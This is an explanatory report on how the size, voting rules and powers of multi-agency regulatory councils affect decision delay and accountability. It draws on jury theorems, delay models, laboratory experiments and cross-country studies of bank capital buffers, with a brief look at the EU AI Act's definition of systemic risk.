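# Decision speed and accountability in regulatory councils made up of many bodies

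## What these councils are and how their speed and accountability can be judged

A multi-body council is a standing body that decides, recommends or coordinates, and whose members represent separate agencies, ministries or national authorities. The best-known examples, the Financial Stability Oversight Council in the United States and the European Systemic Risk Board, monitor the financial system. The European Data Protection Board has a similar structure and brings together the privacy regulators of the EU's member states.

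A committee inside a single agency is different from a council of many bodies, even when it looks similar. *Debiasing Macroprudential Policy* (Keller, 2019) describes how Britain's Financial Policy Committee has five members from outside the Bank of England and votes when it cannot reach consensus. But the committee is part of the Bank, so a parliament unhappy with its decisions knows to summon the Bank.

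The earliest national financial councils date from the early 2000s, and many more were created after the crisis of 2007–09. Brei and Gadanecz (2025), in *Interagency Coordination Bodies and the Speed of Prudential Policy Responses*, found at least one council in 43 of 56 countries. The median council has four member institutions, and the usual members are the central bank, the banking and securities regulators, the deposit insurer and the finance ministry. Some countries involve many more institutions. France, for example, has two councils with twelve distinct member institutions between them.

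### Why governments create them

Risks cross legal boundaries, but the information and powers needed to deal with them are split among several agencies. Brei and Gadanecz give the example of a downturn in which the microprudential supervisor, responsible for the safety of each bank, wants banks to hold more capital. The macroprudential authority, responsible for the financial system as a whole, fears that all banks will meet that demand at once by cutting their lending, which would deepen the downturn. Each authority can follow its own mandate and still make the other's job harder, so governments create councils where they can settle such conflicts. A standing council also spares the legislature from arranging cooperation during an emergency.

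Some of the division of responsibility among agencies is deliberate. In *Responsibility for Failures of Government* (2014), the political theorist Dennis Thompson examined the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill, among other disasters. The main American regulator of offshore drilling also had to promote the industry, and Thompson concluded that lawmakers should assign such conflicting tasks to different agencies. Each split removes a conflict of interest but adds another body to coordinate.

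There is a less flattering explanation too. Some political scientists suspect that politicians set up councils as a token gesture after a crisis and leave the old way of deciding largely intact. A council's legal powers give some indication of whether that has happened, and Brei and Gadanecz sort them into three grades:

| Powers | Countries | What the council can do | Example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
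| Soft | 20 | Share data and analysis, discuss, formulate general policy | Australia |
| Medium | 17 | Warn, recommend, require members to comply or explain | Mexico |
| Hard | 6 | Set a policy tool, designate firms as systemically important, hear appeals | France |

"Comply or explain", or "act or explain", requires a body that receives a recommendation to follow it or give reasons for not doing so. The French council has more power because it sets the countercyclical capital buffer, an extra layer of capital that banks build up in good times and can draw on in bad ones. In the other 37 countries whose councils have soft or medium powers, someone other than the council normally has to make the binding decision.

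### Systemic risk in finance and in the AI Act

Systemic risk is the risk that harm will spread through a whole system rather than stay with one firm. *Regulation (EU) No 1092/2010* (2010), the founding law of the European Systemic Risk Board, defines it for finance as the risk of a disruption in the financial system that could seriously damage the real economy and the European Union's internal market. Under this definition, any type of financial intermediary, market or infrastructure may be systemically important to some degree.

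The EU's AI Act uses the term "systemic risk" more narrowly. Article 3, as the European Commission publishes it, defines it as a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models". A general-purpose model can competently do a wide range of distinct tasks, and other firms can build it into their own products. High-impact capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. The risk must also have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. And it must be able to spread at scale along the value chain, from the model's developer to the businesses and people who use it.

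Under this wording, the threshold moves as the best models improve, so the legal category stays close to what people in the field call frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Harm that arises because thousands of firms rely on the same mediocre model seems to fall outside it, although a financial regulator would readily recognise the pattern. The two definitions share the idea of contagion. One of the examples in Recital 110 of the AI Act is a chain reaction that could affect an entire city, field of activity or community. Such harms would fall under several authorities, which is the usual argument for a council.

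### Four parts of delay

Decision delay is the time from when the authorities learn of a problem, or when a legal duty to decide begins, to a binding decision. People exposed to the risk wait through four stages: noticing the problem, agreeing that it exists, agreeing on a measure, and carrying it out. Decision delay covers only the second and third stages, unless a statute sets an earlier starting point.

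Councils can take years just to notice a financial weakness. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which central banks own, pointed out in *Moving forward with macroprudential frameworks* (2018) that such weaknesses may build up over a long period without acute stress. Markets can look calm in the meantime because investors are taking large risks.

A council's voting rule may account for only a small part of the time it takes to fix a problem. Suppose that five agencies sit on a payments council, and that a large clearing company's backup system cannot carry a full day's traffic. An inspector at one agency discovers the fault 60 days after it arises. On day 100 the council agrees that the fault threatens the payment system. On day 160 it orders the company to build a second site, which is ready on day 280. Both decisions require unanimity, and one agency, whose mandate is to keep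 fees low, delays each of them. If three votes were enough, each decision would take half as long, and the site would be ready on day 230.

| Part of the wait | Unanimity (days) | Three votes of five (days) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Noticing | 60 | 60 |
| Agreeing that there is a problem | 40 | 20 |
| Agreeing on a measure | 60 | 30 |
| Carrying it out | 120 | 120 |
| Total | 280 | 230 |

The majority rule cuts decision delay from 100 days to 50 but shortens the whole wait by less than a fifth. If a customer had complained about the backup system to a different member agency on day 10, an effective duty to pass on such complaints could also have saved 50 days, with decisions still requiring unanimity.

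Voting rules can still affect the outer parts indirectly. Keller cites management research in which the time organisations spent reaching consensus helped them when they implemented the decision, so an outvoted agency may be slow to implement it. If the payments council could only recommend, the measured time would not end with its vote on day 160, because the agency with power over the company would still have to make its own decision.

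### Accountability and the problem of many hands

In judging councils, accountability means that an identifiable decision-maker must explain a decision, or a failure to decide, to a forum that can judge it and impose consequences. The idea comes from the Dutch public administration scholar Mark Bovens, who described accountability in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor, a person or an organisation, must explain and justify its conduct. The forum, such as a parliament, a court or an audit office, can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

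Scholars disagree about whether the definition of accountability should include possible consequences. Bovens included them because they separate being held to account from volunteering information. He preferred "consequences" to "sanctions" because an ombudsman often has no formal power to punish but can still be very effective. The consequences may also come from somebody other than the forum, as when an audit office exposes waste and parliament then puts pressure on the minister. A council that publishes full minutes is transparent, but under this definition it is accountable only if somebody can question its members about the minutes and their answers may have consequences.

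Finding the actor is the harder part with a council. Thompson named this the problem of many hands in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). Because many officials contribute to a decision in many ways, it is hard to hold any one of them responsible for it. The philosophers Braham and van Hees distinguish two situations. In a responsibility void, people's combined actions lead to an outcome for which none of them is responsible. In fragmented responsibility, several people are responsible, but for different features of the outcome. The remedy for a void is to give somebody the power and the duty to act, whereas fragmented responsibility requires a record of who did what.

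Thompson and Bovens wrote mainly about the problem of many hands among officials inside organisations. In a council, the problem also arises between agencies, each of which has many officials of its own. Thompson's oil-spill case is similar. Several agencies oversaw drilling but none had overall authority, and Thompson judged that this arrangement probably contributed to the disaster.

Bovens listed four ways in which a forum can hold an organisation with many members to account, and some suit councils better than others. It can hold the organisation to account as a single body, which works best when the organisation has its own legal identity. It can hold the person at the top responsible, but the chair of a council is rarely the other members' superior. It can hold every member answerable for the whole, which Bovens considered suitable only in special circumstances, such as in small collegiate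 bodies like cabinets. Or it can judge each member by its own contribution, which is the fairest method but requires outsiders to know how each member voted. Even then, members may answer to different forums with different standards, which Bovens called the problem of many eyes.

For each case that follows, this report asks who could have decided, who did, and who must answer for the result. The first question helps in judging omissions, because it is unfair to blame an agency for not using a power it lacked. In the payments example, suppose that two of the five agencies could each have ordered the second site on its own authority. Either could then have decided on day 60. The council decided on day 160, and one member accounts for half of the 100 days in between. If the council votes in secret and each agency reports only to its own ministry, nobody has to answer for the delay.

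### Inaction bias

Even a regulator working alone can be subject to inaction bias, the tendency to put off a measure whose costs are immediate and visible and whose benefits are uncertain and distant. Knot (2014), in *Governance of macroprudential policy*, written while he headed the Dutch central bank, attributed this bias to the fact that financial safeguards impose immediate costs on identifiable firms, while the benefit is a crisis avoided years later. Financial stability is also hard to measure, so a regulator struggles to prove that a given step serves it. Brei and Gadanecz report a further cause from earlier research, which is that authorities with few tools and several goals may prefer doing nothing to causing an unintended side effect. Waiting does not make the choice easier because, as the BIS noted, tightening the rules once the system is already fragile could set off the instability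 that regulators want to prevent.

One group of economists thinks a council would help, because members put pressure on one another and a council can oblige agencies to act together when each would hesitate to go first. It can also force them to disclose data or to justify ignoring a recommendation. Other writers, including Knot, expect the opposite, because an agency that does nothing can use the group to avoid blame.

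The two views can both be right because they concern different audiences. Peer pressure depends on what members can see of each other, while dilution depends on how much parliaments, courts and the public can see of them. A council that meets behind closed doors could push a slow agency along while making it harder for outsiders to discover which agency was slow. Evidence that councils speed up decisions, such as Brei and Gadanecz's finding on some bank-relief measures during the pandemic, would therefore not resolve the worry about accountability.

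### What lawmakers can vary

Lawmakers who design a council can adjust three main variables: its size (the number of member bodies), the overlap between its members' powers, and its voting rule. Each additional member brings information but also another position to reconcile, and it reduces every member's share of the blame. Some councils limit these drawbacks by appointing a lead authority, the one member that runs a case and drafts the decision for the others.

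Mandates overlap when two or more bodies hold legal power over the same firm, activity or risk. Overlap can help because one body may act where another fails to, but it can also give each body a reason to wait for the other. Thompson wanted each overseer to have a precise task, with rules for regular consultation and for which body takes priority in a conflict. He did not object to having multiple overseers as such.

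The voting rule determines how many members it takes to block a decision. If a council has n members, all of them vote, and a decision needs q votes, then n − q + 1 members can block it. In a council of nine, blocking takes five members under simple majority, four under a two-thirds supermajority (a supermajority is any required share above one half), and one under unanimity. Unanimity therefore makes every member a veto holder, meaning a member or body without whose consent the council cannot decide, and each seat added to such a council adds a veto. A quorum, the smallest number of members who must be present for a vote to count, can also let members block a decision by staying away. If the nine-member council has a quorum of six, four absent members can prevent a vote.

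Deadlines and default rules also change how these variables work in practice. A default rule settles what happens in law if the council has not decided by its deadline, and its content determines which side benefits from delay. Without such a rule, a deadline puts some pressure on members but leaves the outcome open. Opponents of a measure need only keep the discussion going if the measure lapses at the deadline, but they have to find enough votes to stop it if the lead authority's draft takes effect instead.

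## Committee size and voting rules in theory and experiment

### Condorcet's jury theorem

The jury theorem, published by the French thinker Condorcet in 1785, is the best-known mathematical argument for letting a group decide. The theorem assumes that a group must choose between two options, one of which is correct, and that each member independently picks the correct one with the same probability, above one half. A majority vote is then more likely to be correct than any single member, and this chance approaches certainty as the group grows.

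Suppose that each member is right 60% of the time. A five-member committee that decides by majority is then right 68% of the time, and a 27-member committee is right 86% of the time. A committee that requires unanimity loses this advantage. If its members vote at once, a good measure passes 8% of the time with five members and about once in a million times with 27. Unanimity also stops almost every bad measure, which is the usual reason for adopting it. The theorem also implies that adding members makes majority decisions less accurate when each member is right less than half the time. If members are right only 40% of the time, a 27-member committee that decides by majority is right just 14% of the time.

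Condorcet's theorem assumes that members vote once, immediately and at no cost, so it does not account for delay. It also assumes that their errors are independent, to which critics have long objected. Maurin and Vidal (2012) summarise the objection in *Monetary Policy Deliberations*, noting that real voters share information and talk to one another. If five agencies all rely on the same central bank forecast, their five votes may contain little more information than one. Finally, the theorem assumes that all members want the same thing, which is often untrue of agencies with different mandates.

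### How long a council waits for its members

In a simple model of decision time, each member takes an average time T to become ready to agree to a measure. This time covers reading the file, consulting lawyers and getting approval from the member's own board. The model assumes that members become ready independently and that their times follow an exponential distribution, so a member that is not ready today has the same chance of becoming ready tomorrow however long it has already taken.

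With five members still undecided, the first of them comes round after T/5 on average, because five independent chances are running at once. Four are then left, and the next takes another T/4. A majority of three therefore takes T/5 + T/4 + T/3, or 0.78T. Unanimity adds T/2 for the fourth member and a full T for the fifth, which makes 2.28T. In general, the expected wait for k agreements among n members is

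T(H_n − H_(n−k)), where H_n = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n.

| Members | Simple majority | Two-thirds | Unanimity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 0.78T (3 votes) | 1.28T (4 votes) | 2.28T |
| 9 | 0.75T (5 votes) | 1.00T (6 votes) | 2.83T |
| 27 | 0.71T (14 votes) | 1.06T (18 votes) | 3.89T |

If T is 30 days, a council of 27 takes about 21 days to decide by majority, 32 days by two-thirds and 117 days by unanimity. As the council grows, the wait for a majority falls slightly and settles near 0.69T, the time by which half of a very large group is ready. The wait for unanimity grows without limit, although each doubling of a large council adds only about 0.69T. Most of that wait is for the slowest members, since the last nine in the council of 27 account for 2.83T of the 3.89T, and the last one alone for T. The last column applies to American financial agencies that must write a rule together,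 because every agency has to consent.

The result for majorities does not depend on the exponential distribution. Dandach, Carli and Bullo (2010), in *Accuracy and Decision Time for Sequential Decision Aggregation*, studied identical, independent decision-makers who each collect evidence until they are ready to answer a yes-or-no question. The group decides as soon as a set number of them have given the same answer. Under majority rule, as the group grows, its decision time approaches a constant and its error rate falls exponentially if individuals are accurate enough.

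Dandach and colleagues also analysed a group that adopts the first answer any member gives. Agencies with overlapping mandates are roughly in this position when each can act alone. Under the formula, five such agencies would take T/5 to act, provided that none holds back in the hope that another will act. But a large group of this kind decides at the earliest moment any member could, so its accuracy depends entirely on how often such early answers are right. That rate can be arbitrarily low, even if the same members are reliable when they take their time.

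The results depend a good deal on the model's assumptions, such as that every member eventually agrees. If one member of a 27-member council never agrees, a majority decision takes 0.75T instead of 0.71T, while a council that requires unanimity never decides. If 13 members never agree, a majority needs all of the other 14, which takes 3.25T. Majority voting is therefore fast only when well under half of the members are permanently opposed.

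If all 27 members are waiting for the same consultant's report, they become ready at the same time, and the council takes time T to decide under any voting rule. Assuming that members become ready independently therefore overstates how much unanimity slows a council whose members share most of their information.

The model also leaves out bargaining and agenda control. A member that is slow to agree may be seeking a change to the text, and it can ask for more the closer the rule is to unanimity. In practice, a chair or lead authority can shorten the wait by drafting a measure it knows the others will accept, or keep a measure off the agenda so that deliberation never begins.

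### Committees that run out of time

Maurin and Vidal modeled a committee that has to accept or reject a proposal and whose members influence one another. Each member starts with a private signal, which is right with the same probability for everyone, and then the members talk. In each round of discussion at most one member changes sides, and the larger camp is more likely to win that member over. Discussion stops if everyone agrees. If time runs out first, the committee votes.

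The time limit puts larger committees at a disadvantage. Maurin and Vidal gave each member three minutes per round in a three-hour meeting, so a committee of five completes 12 rounds and a committee of 20 completes three. With unlimited time, the voting rule would make no difference, because discussion always ends in agreement, though not always on the right answer.

In one of their examples, three of a committee's four members support a proposal that is in fact correct. They can adopt it immediately under majority rule, but an immediate vote would fail under unanimity. After one round of discussion, there is a three-in-four chance that the fourth member has joined the others and a one-in-four chance that support has dropped to two. The discussion therefore raises the chance of adoption under unanimity from zero to 75%. It gains nothing under majority rule, because the committee would have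 adopted the proposal anyway and still would with two votes, since the model treats a tie as a majority.

Maurin and Vidal found that discussion improves decisions under unanimity and worsens them under majority rule. When most members are right at the start, further discussion under majority rule gives a mistaken minority the chance to persuade others. In that case, the best majority committee is as large as possible, partly because a very large one has no time for discussion.

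That conclusion may depend on the model's assumptions that members are swayed by how many others hold a view, and that those who are right argue no better than those who are wrong. If good evidence were more persuasive than bad, discussion could help a majority committee too.

Their result on consensus looks more robust. Committees that decide by unanimity did best with fewer than ten members, for any meeting of up to eight hours. To make about 20 members the best size, they had to extend the meeting to between 32 and 40 hours. They added that large committees can get round this limit in practice because officials hold preparatory meetings that bring members' views closer together. For a council of agencies, much of the delay would then occur in those meetings, where outsiders cannot see it.

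The results for supermajority rules fall between those for simple majority and unanimity. Raising the threshold helps when proposals are less reliable to begin with, or when adopting a bad proposal does more harm than rejecting a good one, as with constitutional amendments and murder trials. Decisions about systemic risk often don't meet these conditions. If failing to act against a dangerous build-up of risk does more harm than acting needlessly, the same reasoning favours a low threshold, and a supermajority rule would reinforce regulators' existing bias towards inaction.

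### Waiting for evidence, and thresholds that fall with time

Some delay is useful because members learn while they wait. In a 2018 model by Chan, Lizzeri, Suen and Yariv, a committee can at each point choose one of two options or keep gathering information. Ginzburg (2024), in *Voting behind the Veil of Ignorance*, describes their members as all wanting the option that fits the facts, but with differing intensity. Chan and colleagues examined how the voting rule and the members' impatience affect the committee's ability to choose correctly.

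When a committee gathers evidence until enough members are satisfied, the voting rule determines which member's standard of evidence must be met. Suppose five members would be satisfied after one, two, three, four and five weeks of evidence, and the evidence keeps pointing the same way. A simple majority decides after three weeks, a four-fifths supermajority after four, and a unanimous committee after five. The supermajority is slower than the simple majority but better informed. Whether the extra week is worthwhile depends on how much new evidence arrives in it, and a fixed threshold does not adjust for that.

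In *Optimal Dynamic Majority-Quorum Rules*, Bhatt, Gehrlein and Valkanova (2026) study when a planner should stop collecting votes and make a decision. The planner wants to adopt the option that most of a fixed number of voters prefer. Votes arrive at random times before a deadline, and each period of waiting reduces the planner's payoff. At every date, the planner can adopt the option that is ahead or wait for more votes. The best policy is to stop once the lead reaches a threshold that depends on both the number of votes already cast and the time left.

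In a committee of seven, three members have voted for a proposal and one against. If the planner began with no view about the split, the chance that most of the seven support the proposal is 13 in 14, because it fails to get a majority only if all three remaining members oppose it. The same two-vote lead would give much less confidence in a majority with hundreds of votes still to come. Quorum and supermajority requirements both follow from this calculation, since both protect against acting before the planner can guess the missing votes with enough confidence.

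The lead required to stop falls to zero at the deadline, when waiting can no longer reveal anything. It falls steadily until then if votes tend to come in early, but it can rise for a while if most come at the end. In a variant of the seven-voter case, with few votes expected before the final date, the best policy is to stop with the 3–1 lead at the first date but to wait with the same lead at the second, when the final date is only one period away.

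Bhatt and colleagues tested a simplified version of the rule on Polkadot, a blockchain network whose token holders vote on spending and on changes to the network. Polkadot's own thresholds already fall over a 28-day voting period. The researchers set the new rule's parameters using the earlier half of their referendums and applied it to the later half, with a tolerated error rate of 2%. The rule would have decided the median referendum on day 11, 15 days sooner than the existing system, and would have differed from the outcome at the deadline in fewer than 2% of cases. Two of the three researchers work for Parity Technologies, which helped build Polkadot, so an independent replication would be useful.

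The same idea can be tried in the delay model. Suppose a council of 27 needs a two-thirds majority until time T and a simple majority after that. By time T, it has the 18 votes needed for two-thirds in 44% of cases, and at least the 14 needed for a simple majority in 92%. Lowering the threshold at time T therefore settles nearly half of all cases immediately. The European Data Protection Board's threshold likewise drops to a simple majority if its members miss their first deadline.

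The result might not hold for a council, which differs from a blockchain electorate. Bhatt and colleagues take the timing of votes as given and assume that voters' preferences are fixed. Council members are few, know each other and know when the threshold will drop. Supporters who are just short of two-thirds have little reason to offer concessions in the final days, since they can wait for the lower threshold.

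### Groups in the laboratory

*Are Two Heads Better Than One?* (Blinder and Morgan 2000) tested the widely held assumption that groups decide more slowly than individuals, using two experiments with groups of five students. The economist Alan Blinder had come to share that assumption while he was vice chairman of the Federal Reserve's board.

In one experiment, students drew balls from an electronic urn that started with equal numbers of red and blue. At a random point within the first ten draws, the mix changed to 70% of one colour, and the students had to say which. They earned 60 points for a correct answer and lost one point for each draw between the change and their answer. In the other experiment, students set the interest rate in a simulated economy to keep unemployment near 5% and inflation near 2%, and had to notice and respond to a shock that hit at some point. In both experiments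 the students played alone and in groups, and each group played under both majority rule and unanimity. Each experiment had 20 sessions.

| Result | Urn | Simulated economy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average delay, individuals | 6.40 draws | 2.45 quarters |
| Average delay, groups | 6.60 draws | 2.30 quarters |
| Average delay, groups under majority rule | 6.85 draws | 2.2 quarters |
| Average delay, groups under unanimity | 6.34 draws | 2.4 quarters |
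| Right direction, individuals | 84.3% | 84.3% |
| Right direction, groups | 89.3% | 90.5% |

Neither difference in delay between groups and individuals was statistically significant. Requiring unanimity did not slow the groups down either. In the urn experiment, groups decided slightly faster under unanimity than under majority rule, and in the simulated economy the difference was too small to distinguish from chance. The delay model predicts that five members should take almost three times as long to reach unanimity as to reach a majority. Blinder and Morgan saw that this did not happen because the students' decisions were far from independent. One group agreed unanimously to decide by majority vote, and whatever the rule, once three or four students agreed, the others nearly always went along at once.

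If five students who are each right 84.3% of the time made independent errors, Condorcet's theorem predicts that their majority would be right about 97% of the time. The groups were right about 90% of the time, most likely because all five members saw the same draws or the same economic data, so misleading data led them to make the same mistakes.

Blinder and Morgan measured delay by how much data a group wanted before acting. They did not time the discussions, though they were "quite certain" that groups took longer by the clock. Their measure is sensible for a central bank that receives new figures every month and meets regularly, because an extra hour of discussion hardly matters. It is less useful for a council that already has the data and is watching a bank fail. They also count from the moment the urn or the economy changes, before anyone could know about it, so their measure includes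 the time spent noticing the change as well as the delay in deciding.

Eight years later, in *Leadership in Groups*, Blinder and Morgan (2008) had 252 Berkeley students run the same simulated economy, this time in groups of four or eight. In half of the groups or slightly more, they added a leader, the student who had scored highest when playing alone. The leader announced the group's decisions, broke ties and earned double points.

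Groups again took about as long as individuals, roughly 3.3 quarters, and groups of eight were no slower than groups of four. The larger groups scored 1.3 points higher out of 100 after adjustment for differences in ability, though this difference was statistically weak. They seem to have scored higher by changing the interest rate less often. Having a leader made no detectable difference to speed or quality.

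Four to eight members is a narrow range, and because these groups decided by majority, the delay model would not predict much difference between the sizes either. The experiment did not test the model's predictions under unanimity, which are 2.08T for four members and 2.72T for eight.

Evidence from real central banks is thin on this point. Blinder and Morgan cite a 2007 survey by Erhart and Vasquez-Paz that found a mean and median of about seven members on monetary policy committees. An earlier survey by Berger and colleagues, cited by Maurin and Vidal, put the average between seven and nine. These sizes fit the theoretical limit of about ten for committees that seek consensus. But countries choose committee sizes for many reasons, including regional representation, and sizes range from three members to more than twenty. Common practice is therefore weak evidence that seven is the right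 number, and weaker still for councils whose seats belong to agencies.

### When the members have different mandates

Every student in a group received the same score (doubled for a leader), so a student who gave way lost nothing. A banking supervisor that gives way to a securities regulator may be neglecting its own legal duty, and its minister or parliament may hold it responsible for the result. Blinder and Morgan pointed out that their groups never disagreed about goals or faced a crisis, and that the task required working something out rather than judging what is right. Their finding that unanimity adds no time is best read as a lower limit on the delay, which applies when members have no reason to hold out.

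Some of the advantage of pooling information should remain in regulatory councils. Agencies with different mandates watch different firms and markets, so their errors may be less alike than those of five students looking at one screen, which would strengthen Condorcet's argument. But their votes reflect their mandates as well as their information. Suppose two of the five members in the earlier example, who were each right 60% of the time, now vote against any measure that would raise costs for the firms they oversee. Such a measure then needs all three remaining votes, so those members are in effect under a unanimity rule even though the council formally decides by simple majority. Good measures of this kind pass 22% of the time, compared with 68% before, and bad ones pass 6% of the time, compared with 32%.

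When interests are opposed, learning can also cause delay. In Ginzburg's model, two factions must both consent to a project. His main example is a legislature considering a railway through two regions. Both would pay for it, but the benefit will go to whichever region a large firm chooses for its new factory, and nobody knows when the firm will announce its choice. Once it does, the losing region will veto the railway.

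In a simplified numerical version, the factory is worth 1, the railway costs each region 0.3, and both regions believe that A has a 60% chance of getting the factory. Region A expects to gain 0.3 and region B 0.1, so both would be better off approving the railway today. But if only an announcement in favour of A could come early, region B does better by waiting. If the announcement comes, B vetoes the railway and avoids the cost. If it does not, the factory looks more and more likely to go to B. Region A keeps voting yes until its chance falls to 30%, and B consents just before then.

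By then there is a 43% chance that an announcement has already ended the project, even though its total benefit exceeds its total cost wherever the factory goes. Waiting raises B's expected gain from 0.1 to 0.23 and reduces A's from 0.3 to zero. If the railway cost each region 0.4 instead, A would withdraw its support sooner, so B would have to consent sooner, and the risk of failure would drop to 33%. Ginzburg found that, in a wide range of cases, a project that is worse for everyone can have a better chance of approval.

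Maurin and Vidal found that more time for discussion always helped committees that had to decide unanimously and whose members shared a goal. In Ginzburg's model, factions learn too much before they decide, and a deadline often leaves them better off overall. In the example of two regions deciding on a railway, the deadline works because both would rather have the railway today than not at all. If an agency on a regulatory council prefers the existing rules, a deadline would need a suitable default rule that applies when the council fails to decide in time.

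Ginzburg contrasts his finding of too much waiting with a 2010 model by Strulovici, in which voters with conflicting interests can learn about a risky option only by trying it, and the committee gives up the experiment too soon. A council may therefore delay too long when it can study a measure in advance, but end a trial too early when it can learn only from the trial.

Of the laboratory results, the one on leaders probably applies least to councils of agencies. Blinder and Morgan chose their leaders for skill at the task, but the groups could do almost everything without them. Ties were rare, and the students playing the 90-minute game shared one goal, so they had nothing to bargain about. The chair of a council of agencies can decide what comes to a vote, broker a compromise between mandates or threaten to publicise a member's refusal, powers that had no use in the game.

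The voting rule also affects whom a parliament can question afterwards. If a council decides by majority and publishes its votes, each member has to defend its own vote. Under unanimity, every member has consented to what the council adopts, so parliament can fairly ask any of them to defend it. When the council adopts nothing, a single member may have blocked the measure, and perhaps only the other members know which one. Maurin and Vidal cite research by Visser and Swank suggesting that committee members who care about their reputation tend to present a united front. A member that held out for months can therefore appear in the published record as one of the measure's supporters.

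## National financial stability committees compared across countries

Laboratory groups share one goal, so they cannot show how central banks, supervisors and finance ministries behave when each has its own mandate to defend. Two cross-country studies of real councils give more direct evidence, but their results conflict on whether small councils do better than large ones. One examines which countries made their banks hold more capital while credit was growing, and the other examines how quickly countries relaxed bank rules when the pandemic began.

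### How the countercyclical capital buffer works

A bank's capital is the money its shareholders lose before depositors and other creditors lose anything. Regulators set the required amount as a percentage of risk-weighted assets, a measure of the bank's loans and investments in which riskier ones count for more. The authorities use the countercyclical capital buffer to raise that percentage when risk is building up across the financial system, usually in a credit boom, and lower it in a downturn. The buffer is part of Basel III, the international standards for bank capital that followed the 2007–09 financial crisis.

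Suppose a bank has £12 billion of capital and a capital requirement of 12% of risk-weighted assets, of which two percentage points are the buffer. It can have up to £100 billion of risk-weighted assets. If it loses £1 billion in a downturn, the remaining £11 billion supports only about £92 billion, so the bank must reduce its lending or accept limits on dividends, share buybacks and staff bonuses until it rebuilds its capital. If the authorities release the buffer, the requirement falls to 10% and the same £11 billion supports £110 billion.

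Banks generally have a year to meet a higher buffer rate, while a release takes effect at once. The authorities therefore have to raise the buffer long before anyone can show that it will be needed, and while borrowers and lenders are still enjoying the boom. Inaction bias should be strongest under these conditions.

In *Financial Stability Governance and Basel III Macroprudential Capital Buffers*, Edge and Liang (2020) counted the countries that had used the countercyclical capital buffer. Hong Kong, Norway and Sweden had a rate above zero in 2015. By May 2019, 14 of the 55 countries with a legal framework for the buffer had used it, and six of those 14 had a rate above 1%.

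### What the councils can do

Rochelle Edge of the Federal Reserve Board and Nellie Liang, then at the Brookings Institution, assembled data on 58 countries. Only 12 had a council (which they call a "financial stability committee") before the financial crisis, and 47 had one by 2017. In the other 11, a single agency was responsible, almost always the central bank. Most councils had three or four member agencies, though the number ranged from two to nine. Finance ministries sat on 40 of the councils and chaired 25.

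Only two of these councils could set the countercyclical buffer themselves, and another 11 could formally recommend a setting or issue an act-or-explain directive about it. Brookings' *Who is in charge of financial stability*, which summarises an earlier version of the data with 41 formal councils, also reports two with direct powers and 11 with act-or-explain powers. Everywhere else the decision remained with an existing authority: the central bank in 34 countries, an independent bank regulator in 15, and the finance ministry or government in four.

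To measure each council's strength, Edge and Liang recorded whether legislation established it and whether it had a designated chair, a voting process and useful tools. Useful tools could be direct control of a policy, act-or-explain powers or a formal role in recommending the buffer. Germany's council has a formal role in recommending the buffer. The central bank supplies the analysis, the council can recommend a rate, and the bank regulator decides.

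A statistical method called cluster analysis then grouped councils with similar features. The 13 strongest had a legal basis, a chair, a voting process and tools. Another eight had all of these except tools. The 13 weakest were mostly informal and seldom voted, and only two of them had tools. The remaining 13 fell in between.

This measure differs from Brei and Gadanecz's soft, medium and hard grades, which depend only on a council's powers. The two datasets also classify Britain differently. Edge and Liang treat the Financial Policy Committee as one of the two councils that set the buffer directly, while Brei and Gadanecz count Britain as having no council because the committee is part of the Bank of England. Because there are so few powerful councils, reclassifying one country can change the results.

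### Strength and size

Edge and Liang used data from 54 countries to estimate the chance that a country's buffer would be above zero in a given year from 2015 to 2019. They controlled for credit growth, economic growth, inflation and the cost of any banking crisis that began in 2007 or 2008. The table shows their estimates for otherwise average countries.

| Council | Average size | Two agencies | Five agencies |
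| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Strongest group | 21% | 50% | 12% |
| Weakest group | 7% | 18% | 3% |

Councils that belonged to neither group had a 15% chance of using the buffer. The estimates imply that each additional agency roughly halves the odds of using it, so a strong council of five agencies is less likely to use it than a weak council of two. Without accounting for council strength, countries whose councils had four or more agencies were also less likely to use the buffer than countries with a single responsible agency. Of the 47 councils, 29 had four or more agencies.

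Edge and Liang attribute this to coordination problems. They also tested another possible explanation, that countries with many agencies have large financial markets outside the banks, where a bank buffer does less good. The effect of committee size remained after they controlled for market development.

A fall of about half with each added member is roughly what we would expect if every agency had to consent and each had an even chance of objecting. But Edge and Liang recorded only whether a council had a voting process, not whether it required a majority or unanimity, so their results can't show whether a different voting rule would make large councils more willing to act.

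They also reported that strong councils respond more to credit booms. When credit growth is one standard deviation above average for two years, the chance of using the buffer rises from 21% to 50% with a strong council, and from 7% to 18% with a weak one. Most of this difference comes from the form of the statistical model. In the model, faster credit growth multiplies the odds by much the same amount everywhere, which produces a larger rise in percentage points for countries that start closer to 50%. The odds rise about fourfold with a strong council and threefold with a weak one. The model has no separate term to test whether strong councils respond more to credit growth.

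The estimated probabilities were highest, between 45% and 50%, where the council or finance ministry set the buffer or the council formally advised on it. In the same estimates, the probability for central banks was 18%. In another version, it was 14% for central banks and 13% for independent bank regulators. Edge and Liang suggest that an authority with a new power has to create a procedure for assessing systemic risk and explaining its decisions, whereas an existing regulator can add the task to its ordinary work.

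That explanation is plausible, but it offers little support for giving the power to a council in particular. Only six countries gave the power to a council or ministry. In four of them it went to the ministry or government, and the other two were Britain and France. If the British committee counts as part of the central bank, France is the only country in the data where a council of separate agencies set the buffer itself.

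The result on strength also depends partly on Britain and France. When Edge and Liang removed both from the strongest group, the estimated effect shrank and was no longer statistically significant (its t-statistic was 1.63, below the usual threshold of about 1.96). The estimated probability for the remaining strong councils was still 18%, so strength may matter even without direct control, but the evidence is weak.

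A comparison with other capital rules supports Edge and Liang's argument. Strong councils made no difference to the permanent capital surcharge for systemically important banks, or to how early a country phased in the capital conservation buffer, another part of Basel III. If countries with strong councils simply favoured high bank capital, they would probably have adopted tougher rules there too. Edge and Liang think strong councils matter for the countercyclical buffer because regulators must reassess it regularly, whereas they set the other two requirements once or infrequently, largely by international formula.

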